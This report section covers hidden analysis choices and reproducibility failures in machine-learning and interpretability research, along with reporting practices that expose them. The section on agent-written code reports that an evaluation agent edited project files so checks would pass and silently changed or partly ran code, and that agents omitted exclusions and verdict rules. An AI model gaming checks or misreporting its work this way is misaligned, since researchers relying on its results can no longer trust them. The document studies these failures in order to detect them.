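Bugs and defaults in libraries such as TransformerLens and Captum show that a hidden step can change a result, but not how often this happens in published work. Researchers have counted related failures in machine-learning code, and have begun to count them in interpretability research and in code that AI agents write. Most of these counts cover failures that someone could detect afterwards, such as a crash or a number that changes on a second run.

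### Data leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches a model before the test, so the model scores better than it would on new cases. Suppose a hospital has three scans of each patient, and a researcher splits the scans at random into training and test sets. Many patients will have scans in both sets, and the model can score well by recognising the patients. Like a silent exclusion, leakage raises no error and produces a score that looks normal.

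Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected surveys from 17 fields that had found leakage in 294 papers. They have since extended the list on a Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. The latest version, from May 2024, covers 41 surveys, 30 fields and 648 affected papers.

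The twenty surveys that also give the number of papers they reviewed found leakage in a combined 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 per cent. The shares range from 15 per cent in a neuroimaging survey to 100 per cent in two small surveys. A survey of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the combined share is 48 per cent. These percentages probably overstate the problem in machine learning as a whole, because people tend to survey fields where they suspect trouble. The total of 648, however, is an underestimate, and Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that it is a vast one, because researchers in most fields haven't looked systematically.

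Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found errors in four. In three of the four, the errors involved imputation. One paper filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and the other two incorrectly reused an imputed dataset. If the imputation draws on the outcome column, a filled-in value in a test row can carry information about whether a war broke out there. All four papers had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, but the advantage largely disappeared after correction. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by reviewing the code, and nobody could have found them from the papers alone.

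How much a leak matters depends on its type. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compares the AUROC of the same analyses with and without particular leaks on 2,047 datasets.

| Leak | Average rise in AUROC | Share of datasets with a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting steps such as scaling or encoding on all the data | At most 0.005 | – |
| Using test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 | 76% |
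| Choosing among model configurations by their test scores | 0.040 | 92% |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 | 92% |

The last row describes a silent exclusion if the paper doesn't mention the other nine runs. When scores from different seeds follow a bell curve, the best of ten is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so even a small standard deviation of 0.03 inflates the result by about 0.045. Roth found that the effect disappeared once datasets reached about 5,000 rows, because scores vary less between seeds on larger datasets.

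An average over many datasets can be close to zero even when the effect on one of them is large, so the near-zero effect in the first row does not necessarily contradict the civil-war papers. Roth's experiments also test scaling, encoding and similar steps rather than imputation on its own. All the datasets are tables with two classes to predict, and Roth leaves open whether the results apply to text or images.

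Some errors show up in the published numbers. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a check of 100 highly cited papers on medical image processing, which found inconsistent performance figures in about 30 per cent of them. For example, if a test set has 20 patients with a disease, a model cannot detect 83 per cent of them, because 16 patients are 80 per cent and 17 are 85 per cent. Detecting 15 out of 18 would give 83 per cent, so the impossible figure may come from a program that dropped two patients. It may also be a typing error, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

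### Running published notebooks again

A Jupyter notebook combines code, its output and text in one file, and researchers often publish one with a paper. For *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2024) wrote a program that finds such notebooks, installs the software they need and reruns them.

| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found in code repositories linked to biomedical papers | 27,271 |
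| Written in Python | 22,578 |
| Listed the software packages they need | 15,817 |
| All listed packages could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave results identical to the original | 879 |

The 879 successes are 73 per cent of the notebooks that ran to the end, 8.5 per cent of those the program tried to run, and 3.9 per cent of those in Python. Samuel and Mietchen report every stage, so readers can choose the denominator that suits their question. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an earlier study with a similar outcome, in which 24 per cent of notebooks on GitHub ran and 4 per cent gave the same results.

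Nearly all the failures were obvious, since 9,185 notebooks stopped with an error. Another 324 finished without an error but gave different results, and these are more relevant to this report. They make up 27 per cent of the notebooks that finished without an error, although some of the differences may be harmless, such as a date in the output or a random number generated without a fixed seed.

Two studies from 2026 suggest that reproducibility has improved only a little. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) ran 443 of the same notebooks in containers, isolated software environments built separately for each repository. They also used a program to infer the required packages from each notebook's code, even if its author had not listed them. This fixed 66.7 per cent of the earlier failures caused by missing or incompatible packages, but 53.7 per cent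 of the notebooks still reproduced their original output poorly. *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) examined 19 notebooks by hand and fully reproduced two. Of the 15 that clearly failed, 11 lacked data files.

The container program also has a fallback. It runs every notebook in Python 3.10, although some in the sample were written for versions as old as 2.7. `3/2` is 1 in Python 2.7 but 1.5 in Python 3. Most notebooks from that era would crash because printing text also works differently, but one that didn't crash could give a different answer without warning.

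All these projects compare new output with old output, so they detect only steps whose effect changes between runs. A notebook that drops the same seven latents every time counts as reproduced.

### Many analysts, one dataset

Two teams can also reach different results when neither has made a mistake. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which Breznau and colleagues gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a random sample of 20 teams, about 22 per cent of the statistical models showed a significant negative effect, 19 per cent showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect.

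The teams differed in how they measured immigration, which countries and survey years they included, and what kind of model they fitted. Most of these choices are defensible. A reanalysis found that researchers' prior views about immigration were associated with both their choices and their conclusions. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions.

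Alizadeh and colleagues also measured what happens when a paper leaves such choices out. They asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to reproduce 72 coefficients from the 2014 article that had started the debate. Neither the article nor its supplement described four of the decisions behind the sample and the variables:

- how to treat the value 999,996, which stands for "no answer" in the 1996 income data
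- how to fill in self-employment for people outside the labour force
- how to convert two different sets of education codes into three categories
- which country to use as the baseline

Different reasonable readings changed the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. With the original code, both agents reproduced every coefficient. Without it, Claude Code exactly matched the published figures less than 1 per cent of the time on average, and Codex matched them 39 per cent of the time when it had the model specifications and the published results. But when the agents knew the specifications, they got the same sign and level of significance for more than 91 per cent of coefficients, so in this case the undocumented exclusions and imputations seldom changed the conclusion, though they nearly always changed the exact figures.

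### Circuits that change between runs

The closest equivalent in interpretability is *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026), a study of how much circuits vary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard repeatedly searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using three standard tasks: the name task, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a year later than the one in the prompt.

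Researchers describe a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between a model's components. Scoring an edge exactly requires activation patching on that edge alone, with a separate run for each edge. Most studies therefore use edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the difference between the original activation and its replacement by the gradient. The program then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the most important edges.

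Méloux and colleagues measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14, the overlap is 14/26, or 0.54.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The same prompts, resampled at random with repeats | 0.56 |
| A new set of prompts of the same kind | 0.79 |
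| The same prompts, reworded | 0.80 |

The researchers didn't reword the prompts for the verb task, so the rows cover slightly different tasks. They tentatively suggest that a circuit needs an average overlap above 0.8 under resampling to count as stable.

All this variation arose without any change in settings. Some of it comes from the models, because an edge's importance differs between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score was often about half its mean. EAP added more noise, and the standard deviation of its scores often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would still reduce the standard error to about a tenth of the mean. So the edges that appear in some results but not others are presumably mostly those near the cut-off, and the overlap measure gives them the same weight as the strongest edges.

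Changing the settings had a larger effect. On the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination gave a circuit of 28 edges. Changing how the program combines scores and what it substitutes for an activation gave a circuit of 10 edges, only three of which were in the first (an overlap of 0.086). The low overlap is partly due to the circuits' sizes, since circuits of 10 and 28 edges can't have an overlap above 0.36. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20 per cent of prompts, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either. A reader who saw one circuit without its settings would not know that the other existed.

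On the name task, the outputs of the circuits in the same model differed from the model's own on at least 69 per cent of prompts. These circuits hardly describe how the model does the task, so their low overlap is better evidence of a weak method than of a hidden choice. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report and justify their settings, but didn't count how many published papers fail to do so.

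### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. It tested a very large number of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a significance threshold of 5 per cent, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 significant results.

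*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. The researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights, which cannot have learned anything about language. They searched its activations and found several patterns that correlated with whether the review was positive. They had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons, and don't expect these correlations to survive it.

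A probe trained on the same activations also did better than chance, and multiple testing doesn't account for the result. Random weights scramble the words in a sentence but don't erase them, so a classifier can still learn to recognise a word such as "awful". The probe's accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain this information, but doesn't show that the network computed the sentiment.

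The paper distinguishes four causes of misleading explanations. Estimation error covers noise, sensitivity to settings and missing corrections. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth cause is that a study may measure something other than what is claimed, as with the probe. The paper treats non-identifiability as the most fundamental. Better reporting wouldn't remove it, because two groups could each disclose every setting and still have incompatible explanations, with no evidence to decide between them.

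This position paper gives a reason to worry about loading errors. If some weights are missing from a file, a loader may leave random starting values in their place, and an analysis that produces plausible results on a random network won't reveal the mistake. The paper recommends running each analysis on a randomised copy of the model. An equally strong result in the copy would be a warning sign that the weights didn't load or that the finding doesn't depend on training. The paper gathers examples, so it doesn't show what share of published findings would also appear in a random network.

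### How reliable SAE scores are

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the metrics in SAEBench, including the spurious-correlation test described earlier. Another metric, targeted probe perturbation, uses one classifier for each category, such as a profession. It switches off the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the others.

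Chanin first ran each metric five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds. The difference between two single runs is significant at the 5 per cent level only if it exceeds about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five scores.

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
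| Spurious correlations, 10 latents off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted perturbation, 50 latents off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For the last metric, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. Karvonen and colleagues required their metrics to be deterministic, but a fixed seed only makes the program repeat the same random choices.

The automated interpretability score is fairly steady by comparison, which makes a fixed rule for bad cases more dangerous. In the earlier example, counting the 3 per cent of unreadable replies as zeros lowered the mean by 0.024. That is larger than 0.016, so a researcher could mistake the effect of the rule for a real difference between two dictionaries.

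Two of the metrics, those for spurious correlations and targeted perturbation, have a more basic fault. Chanin followed four SAEs through training and found that their scores on both metrics fell, at least with 500 latents switched off. Taken at face value, this would mean that training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, the spurious-correlation score was negatively related to true quality when many latents were off. Better reporting would not fix these metrics, and Chanin advises against using them to evaluate SAEs.

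Chanin also trained four similar variants of one SAE design from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that were clearly distinguishable from chance, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. On several other metrics, a different variant won for each seed. The similar SAEs also ranked in partly opposite orders when probed with one latent and with ten, with a rank correlation of −0.4. Reporting only one of these probing results can therefore decide which SAE wins, although Chanin didn't check how often published comparisons report only one.

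### Analysis code written by AI agents

AI agents now write and run whole analyses, including interpretability research. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent called MechEvalAgent that reruns the code of interpretability projects and compares it with the written report. They tested it on 30 projects: ten replications of known results by agents, ten answers to open questions by agents, and ten projects by people.

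In one replication of work on how a model completes acronyms, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The original code used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`), and the agent's report didn't mention this. This is a silent exclusion in the strict sense, and the human expert who reviewed the project missed it. The exclusion evidently wasn't meant to inflate the result, since the full dataset gave a higher score.

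Another project's code fell back to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. The human reviewer noticed the change and criticised it as unjustified, but the reason was visible only in the code. Other problems were easier to see. One report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit, even though the circuit retained −4.2 per cent of the model's performance.

MechEvalAgent evaluated 30 projects three times each, and more than 90 per cent failed at least one reproducibility check. The figure is high partly because a project failed a check if any of the three evaluations found a problem. Some checks also cover matters such as repeated code, which don't affect the result. More relevant here, seven of the 30 projects (23.3 per cent) had code that didn't match the plan.

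MechEvalAgent, which runs a project's code, agreed with the human experts more than 80 per cent of the time, far more often than an evaluator that could read only the report. It found 67 of the 87 failures that the experts had identified, plus 51 that they had missed. But in early tests it sometimes edited a project's files so that a check would pass, and when told to rerun the exact code it occasionally ran only some functions or changed the code without saying so. The researchers restricted its access to the files and wrote stricter prompts, which they credit with nearly solving the first problem.

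Agents are also poor at noticing their own mistakes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents sequences of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests individually completed only about half of the sequences. The researchers attribute this to agents not checking their work. Agents built on errors they hadn't noticed, and when asked to review code, they could barely distinguish correct code from incorrect code. The study covered general programming, where failed tests often expose errors. Analysis code usually has fewer tests, so the problem could be worse there, but the study didn't measure that.

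To study how agents draw conclusions, Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code and Codex each analyse the immigration data 20 times. Every plan implied at least 14 statistical models, but three Codex runs returned only two each, at most 14 per cent of the number implied. Claude Code usually ran far more models than it had planned.

The researchers then told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's runs that declared support rose from 10 to 90 per cent, though its estimates hardly changed. The increase came mainly from leaving out the rule for turning estimates into a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. A check that compared only the coefficients would have missed this. Because the instruction was explicit, the increase shows how easily a user can steer the agent's verdict. It doesn't measure how often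 an agent does this unprompted. When the researchers instead gave the agents a persona with anti-immigration views, the agents changed their methods but not their verdicts.

Agents sometimes correct for selective reporting without being asked. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) warns that these corrections provide no statistical guarantee and proposes a procedure, selective replay, that detects selective reporting and adjusts the statistics for it.

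An agent's code could also catch an error and return made-up data in place of the missing result. For example, if a file of activations fails to load, the code might generate random numbers of the same shape so the rest of the program can run. Bai and colleagues' checks could expose such a substitution, but neither they nor Alizadeh and colleagues report how often it occurs.

### When the system is designed to change method

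*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes, tests and revises hypotheses about how models work. The system has a library of 32 interpretability methods, each with code and instructions. The instructions list common ways the method fails, so that the system can adjust the settings or "select an alternative when the initial analysis is unsuccessful".

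This fallback is deliberate and often sensible. If a probe crashes because the model stores its activations in an unusual format, a different method may still answer the question. But "unsuccessful" could also describe an analysis that ran properly and found nothing, in which case each new method adds another chance of a false positive. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, five independent attempts have a 23 per cent chance of at least one. The true figure would probably be lower, because the methods would all use the same model and data and so would not be fully independent.

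Mechanist partly guards against this. A separate agent checks that the reported results come from experiments that actually ran, and tests whether the conclusions hold when the method, dataset or model changes. If they don't, another agent sends the hypothesis or the experiment back for revision. This repeats until the results pass or the revision budget runs out.

The system saves its proposals, experimental plans, results and checks in files, along with reviewers' comments and the state of each revision. Wang and colleagues describe these files but don't mention a separate log of method changes. Someone with access to the files could probably reconstruct a change by comparing the plan with the code and results, as long as later plans don't overwrite earlier ones. Someone with only the final report would learn of the change only if the system included it there.

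Wang and colleagues tested how reliably Mechanist runs experiments by giving it the main claims of 16 papers without the papers or their code. Three human experts scored the attempts, and one group of criteria covered whether the system used the specified data and models without silently substituting smaller datasets or leaving out models. Mechanist scored 92.2 per cent on this group, and Claude Code scored lower. In one experiment, Mechanist used the specified method for finding directions in a model's activations, but Claude Code used a different one. The score also covers other matters, such as whether the conclusions match the numbers, so the remaining 7.8 per cent isn't a rate of silent substitution. Mechanist's developers ran the comparison themselves, and two AI judges found smaller differences between the systems than the human experts did.

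### Failures that leave no trace

All these studies can detect a failure only if it leaves a trace, such as an error message, a number that changes, or code that contradicts a plan. They also cover only what researchers choose to publish. Samuel and Mietchen, for example, could test only shared notebooks, and researchers who share their code may be more careful than those who don't. Nobody knows the failure rate among projects that weren't shared.

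None of these sources measures how often silent exclusions occur in interpretability. Bai and colleagues come closest, with mismatches in seven of 30 projects, but these include other kinds of mismatch, such as a repository that lacked the code for two reported experiments. The 30 projects were not a random sample, and agents had produced two thirds of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of projects with mismatches would run from about 12 to 41 per cent. Noël's audit of five papers covers only what the papers report, and the bugs in padding and graphics processors are individual cases that can't be used to calculate a rate.

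Measuring the rate directly would require running the code for a random sample of published results and counting the cases at each stage to check whether the paper accounts for those that drop out. If the true rate were about 20 per cent, estimating it to within five percentage points would require roughly 250 papers. Bai and colleagues' experts often needed more than 3.35 hours for a project written by people, and at that pace 250 papers would take over 800 hours. MechEvalAgent took about an hour per project, but it missed 20 of the 87 failures the experts found.

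## Practices that make the choices visible

Checking a published analysis takes hours partly because few programs save the number of cases left after each step. A program could record these counts as it runs with almost no extra work, and medical journals already ask for similar counts in reports of clinical trials.

### An exclusion record

Since 1996, a guideline called CONSORT has set out what researchers should include when they report a randomised trial. The latest version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a template for a flow diagram. The diagram starts with everyone the researchers considered for the trial, ends with the patients in the main analysis, and gives the number of people lost at each step and the reasons. The reasons matter because, as *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out, patients who drop out of a trial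 are unlikely to be typical of those who entered it.

An SAE evaluation can have the same kind of record. The one below is for an invented evaluation of a dictionary with 16,384 latents. The program read 40,000 windows of 256 tokens (10,240,000 in total) and masked the first position in each window, which left 10,200,000 tokens.

| Step | Latents removed | Reason | Latents left |
|---|---|---|---|
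| Full dictionary | – | – | 16,384 |
| Activity check | 1,204 | No activation in 10,200,000 tokens | 15,180 |
| Minimum examples | 2,180 | Fewer than 200 activating examples | 13,000 |
| Random sample | 12,000 | Not drawn; sampling saves compute | 1,000 |
| Description | 6 | Explainer's reply unreadable twice | 994 |
| Scoring | 14 | Judge's reply unreadable twice | 980 |
| Mean detection score: 0.80 | – | – | 980 |

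The removals add up to 15,404, and 16,384 − 15,404 = 980. A program can do this subtraction after every filter and stop if the result doesn't match the number of items left. This check would have caught the change in Hugging Face's transformers library that made older code keep only the first text in each batch. With a batch size of 32, only one text would come out, and no filter would have removed the other 31.

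The first count in an exclusion record has to come from the source, such as the size of the dictionary or the length of the dataset. In the replication whose code used only the first 20 examples, a record that began after the line selecting them would have shown 20 examples at both the start and the end. An exclusion record misses fallbacks, because they don't remove any cases, and it doesn't show whether the dropped cases differ from the kept ones. Keeping the record takes about one line of code per filter.

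Noël's ablation study shows why papers should report a separate count for each filter. Of 240 sampled latents on the larger model, 131 passed a first filter for common positions and 93 passed a second. On the smaller model, the numbers were 85 and 53. Noël reports keeping 55 and 35 per cent of the latents, which is correct for the first filter, but the main comparison covers only 39 and 22 per cent. Readers can work this out only by combining numbers from different parts of the paper.

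Medical researchers often leave flow diagrams incomplete. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* (Hopewell, Hirst and colleagues, 2011) examined 469 trial reports from 2009, of which 56 per cent had a diagram. Of the 236 diagrams for the most common trial design, only 18 were complete, and 54 per cent gave the number of patients in the main analysis. In some, the numbers didn't add up. The researchers also searched the full text of 54 papers with incomplete diagrams. Only half of these diagrams gave the number of patients analysed, but 94 per cent of the papers gave it somewhere, so most papers that left the number out of the diagram reported it elsewhere. Software that fills in the record automatically would avoid both missing numbers and numbers that don't add up.

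### Coverage beside the average

In the sample record, 980 of 16,384 latents (6 per cent) have a score, but this understates how much of the dictionary the mean score represents. The random sample stands for all 13,000 latents that passed the filters, so leaving out 12,000 of them doesn't bias the mean. If 2 per cent of the 13,000 would also have failed at the description or scoring step, the mean represents 12,740 latents, or 78 per cent of the dictionary.

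The other 22 per cent could change the result, so the researcher should report the mean under at least one other treatment of them.

| Treatment of the missing 22 per cent | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.80 |
| Counted as 0.5 (chance) | 0.73 |
| Worst-case bounds | 0.62 to 0.84 |

A caption has room to report a mean as "0.80 (coverage 78%; 0.73 with missing latents at chance)", and the extra figures require no new measurements. If a rival dictionary has full coverage and a mean of 0.78, readers can see that the ranking depends on how the missing latents are treated.

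The second figure is still an assumption, and the bounds may be too wide to be useful. It is often better to score some of the dropped latents. Suppose the researcher draws 100 of the 2,180 rare latents at random, scores them on whatever examples exist, and gets a mean of 0.70. The estimated mean for all live latents is then

(13,000 × 0.80 + 2,180 × 0.70) / 15,180 = 0.79

The minimum of 200 examples therefore made little difference to the mean for live latents. Checking this adds about a tenth to the compute needed for scoring.

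If nobody can score the dropped cases, it still helps to describe how they differ from the kept ones. Noël compared latents that passed the position filter on a small amount of text with latents that passed only with more text. On the smaller model, the apparent disagreement between dictionaries was 10.6 per cent of the variance for the first group and 32.3 per cent for the second. The filter therefore tends to remove the latents with the most disagreement, so the published figure is probably too low.

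Reporting a second figure also gives researchers a new choice to exploit. Someone who wants a small difference could count missing latents as 0.7 and call that a cautious assumption. Deciding how to count missing latents before seeing any scores prevents this. Printing the bounds also prevents it, because they depend only on the coverage, the mean and the limits of the scale. Bounds aren't available for a measure with no upper limit, such as KL divergence.

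### Settings that stop the run

A strict program stops when it reaches a layer without a rule or an unexplained NaN. The error message names the layer and the setting that would allow the run to continue, perhaps `allow_gradient_fallback=True`. If the user turns that setting on, the program records it and the affected layers in the results file, so anyone who opens the file later can see that a fallback occurred. Captum's LRP already stops at unknown layers, and Inspect stops by default when scoring code crashes.

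After fixing a fault in how the program sampled latents, Noël created new result files, but the analysis mistakenly kept reading some of the old ones. It compared results from a smaller and a larger amount of text, although the two files shared only seven of 240 latents. The difference between the samples looked like an effect of using more text. Noël then added a check to a script, which now compares two files only if they share at least 80 per cent of their latents.

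Strict settings catch only the problems a programmer anticipated. They wouldn't have caught the wrong logits from a Mac's graphics processor, because those logits were ordinary numbers.

Stopping the program gets the attention of users who would ignore a warning. But users may turn on the permissive setting in every script to avoid being interrupted. The results file would still record what happened for other people to see, but the users would be no better protected than before. False alarms make users more likely to do this, so an attribution tool should stop for a layer it doesn't recognize if that layer picks the largest value in a region, but not if it only rearranges numbers.

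A more serious objection is that strict settings can ruin long runs. If scoring 1,000 latents takes ten hours and the 900th produces a NaN, stopping could waste nine hours of work. To reduce this risk, the program can first run one short text through the whole model, which would reveal most unknown layers within minutes. It can also save each score as soon as it is ready, so that the user can resume the run. For failures that affect single latents, it can continue until the share of failures reaches a limit.

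Researchers can base the limit on the accuracy they need. If scores lie between 0 and 1, leaving out 2 per cent of the sampled latents can shift the mean score by at most 0.02. The sample record has 20 failures in 1,000, exactly 2 per cent, so a researcher who needs to detect differences of 0.01 between dictionaries should set a lower limit and investigate the failures.

Nobody seems to have compared strict and lenient defaults in interpretability software. The argument for strict defaults rests on individual cases like Noël's, and it is unclear how often users would turn them off.

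### Checks and tests with known answers

Some properties must hold for any correct result, so a program can check them without knowing the right answer. The convergence gap tests one such property, and nnterp tests several others when it loads a model.

Noël recommends checking an SAE's explained variance against its expected value before measuring anything else. For the Gemma Scope dictionary that scored 0.863 with the first position excluded and −3.5 with it included, one line of code could stop the program unless the value is between 0.84 and 0.88. The check is easy to add, but it requires knowing the expected value, and it would miss a fault that left the explained variance unchanged.

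In a known-answer test, the developer runs the tool on a case small enough to work out by hand. In the earlier example of x³, Captum's current code gives 81 instead of 27, so the test would fail and expose the missing rule. A library could test every common operation this way before each release, and the full set of tests would take seconds. Testing an SAE metric requires artificial data with known features, which takes more work to build and may be simpler than real activations.

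A network with random weights offers another kind of known answer, because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this comparison can take little compute even for large models. It requires no retraining, and some versions, such as shuffling the labels or giving a single block new random weights, need at most one run of the model.

Suppose a probe for sentiment is right 85 per cent of the time on the real model, and the researcher repeats the analysis on 20 randomised copies. The p-value is

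(1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (number of copies + 1)

If none of the 20 copies reaches 85 per cent, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty copies are therefore enough for a basic test, but a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99. The test would expose a method that finds equally good explanations for the random copies and the real model. It can't show that an explanation of the real model is correct, because several incompatible explanations might all score higher than those found for the random copies.

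### Running every defensible version

In a multiverse analysis, the researcher lists every choice that could reasonably have been made differently, runs the analysis for each combination of options and reports all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method for psychology in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, pointing out that the same raw data can yield many processed datasets, each with its own result.

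Suppose a researcher compares dictionaries A and B using three minimum numbers of examples (1, 50 and 200), two text collections, two window lengths and two judges. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, but only eight need separate scoring runs, because the researcher can apply the minimums to saved scores. Suppose A has the higher mean score in 20 combinations, and B in the four with short windows and a minimum of 200. The researcher then knows that the ranking depends on these two settings, and can investigate the latents those settings remove.

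A wins in 20 of 24 combinations, but that does not mean it has an 83 per cent chance of being better. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, discuss this mistake, known as the "illusion of probability". If the researcher added two more minimums below 50 and A won every new combination, A's share would rise to 36 of 40, or 90 per cent, even though the dictionaries had not changed.

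Researchers often use a regression with one term per decision to find out which decisions matter most. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) explains that this assumes each decision has a separate effect. In the example, B wins only when a short window and a high minimum occur together, so such a regression would misrepresent the pattern.

Deciding what to include is harder than running the combinations. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) call an analysis defensible if it could survive peer review as the only analysis in a paper. They add that two reasonable options may be unreasonable together, and that defensible analyses aren't always interchangeable. For example, a researcher can defend either leaving dead latents out of an average or counting them as zeros, but the two averages answer different questions. Putting both in one multiverse would make the evidence look more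 uncertain than it is. Rohrer and colleagues describe a published multiverse with this problem. A critic showed that much of the wide variation in its results came from models that no longer made sense once the research question was precise.

The conclusion can also depend on which analyses a multiverse includes. Rohrer and colleagues give the example of two teams that studied teenagers' use of digital technology with the same three datasets. One team's multiverse showed only a small association with well-being. The other team disputed some of the first team's choices, ran its own multiverse, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Researchers can also leave out a multiverse that doesn't support their conclusion. Short and colleagues recommend registering the list of analyses in advance, which makes both kinds of selection easier to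 detect but doesn't settle which analyses belong on the list.

The running time of a multiverse analysis grows quickly with the number of decisions. *Understanding and Supporting Debugging Workflows in Multiverse Analysis* (2022) gives the example of five decisions with four options each, or 1,024 combinations. At one hour each on a single machine, they would take about 43 days, and a bug in one option would affect 256 of them. *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses* (2023) proposes running a sample of the combinations to estimate how much each decision matters. Its dashboard also shows warnings before the run finishes, so a researcher can fix a bug early.

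Some interpretability work already makes these choices visible on a small scale. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits with seven combinations of settings and compared each circuit with the median one. In one Llama model, the overlap was always at least 0.53 on the verb task but fell as low as 0.07 on the name task, so the settings mattered far more for the name task. They recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under particular settings.

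Noël tested whether a latent's effect is larger when the SAE's decoder trains freely than when training keeps it close to its random starting values. With free training, the effect was 1.11 times as large (95 per cent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.27) in one comparison and 1.36 times as large (1.24 to 1.58) in the other, depending on how strictly the constrained decoder was held. Across all eight possible pairs of dictionaries, some of which also differed in other settings, the ratio ranged from 1.01 to 2.30. A researcher who reported only one pair could have claimed almost no advantage or more than a doubling.

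In machine learning more broadly, *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) repeated an experiment on training methods and found that claims about which method was better depended heavily on the learning rate. Such studies show that multiverse analysis can expose fragile results, but there seems to be no direct evidence on whether researchers who use it publish fewer wrong conclusions.

### Versions and resolved defaults

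A resolved default is the value a program used for a setting that the user left open. If a user leaves SHAP's tree explainer on "auto", the results file should include the method SHAP used. If the file included only "auto", a later reader would have to work out which method that meant in that version of SHAP.

In *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that relies on machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) ask researchers to identify the exact version of their code and every software package, give details of their hardware, and provide a script that reproduces all the results. A program can automatically record most of this in a file of a few kilobytes. A reader could tell from it whether two papers used TransformerLens with processed or original weights, or whether SHAP kept ten features or all of them.

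A saved random seed isn't always enough to repeat a sample. Noël's program originally drew its sample from the latents that were active in all six dictionaries. If that group changed by a single latent between runs, the same seed selected an almost entirely different sample. Saving the list of selected latents solves this problem. Noël also found that some confidence intervals changed whenever an unrelated calculation appeared earlier in the program, because both drew random numbers from the same sequence.

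Recording a judge model's version number may not be enough either, since Kapoor and colleagues warn that companies can change proprietary models without adequate notice. If researchers save the judge's replies as well as the scores, others can recalculate the average under a different rule for unreadable replies, even after the company withdraws the model.

All this should be public when the paper appears. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93 per cent of those authors didn't. Even with complete files, the code may not run. The editors of a special issue on predicting children's lives spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers, with the authors' help, and succeeded with seven.

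### Reporting standards

A standard tells authors which of these details to put in the paper. Noël proposes one for studies that switch off single latents. It asks researchers to:

- report where in the text they measured the effect, and at how many positions per latent
- divide the effect by the length of the vector they removed
- drop special tokens before calculating any average, and check the explained variance
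- report the range of results across different ways of training the dictionary

The second item is too strict. The raw effect and the adjusted effect measure different things, and in Noël's own data they went in opposite directions, so a paper should report both. It should also show how the result changes as the most extreme latents are removed one by one. In one sample of 240, removing a single latent cut a ratio of variances from 42 to 7. The protocol comes from one researcher's work on two models from the same family, and it still needs testing on other models.

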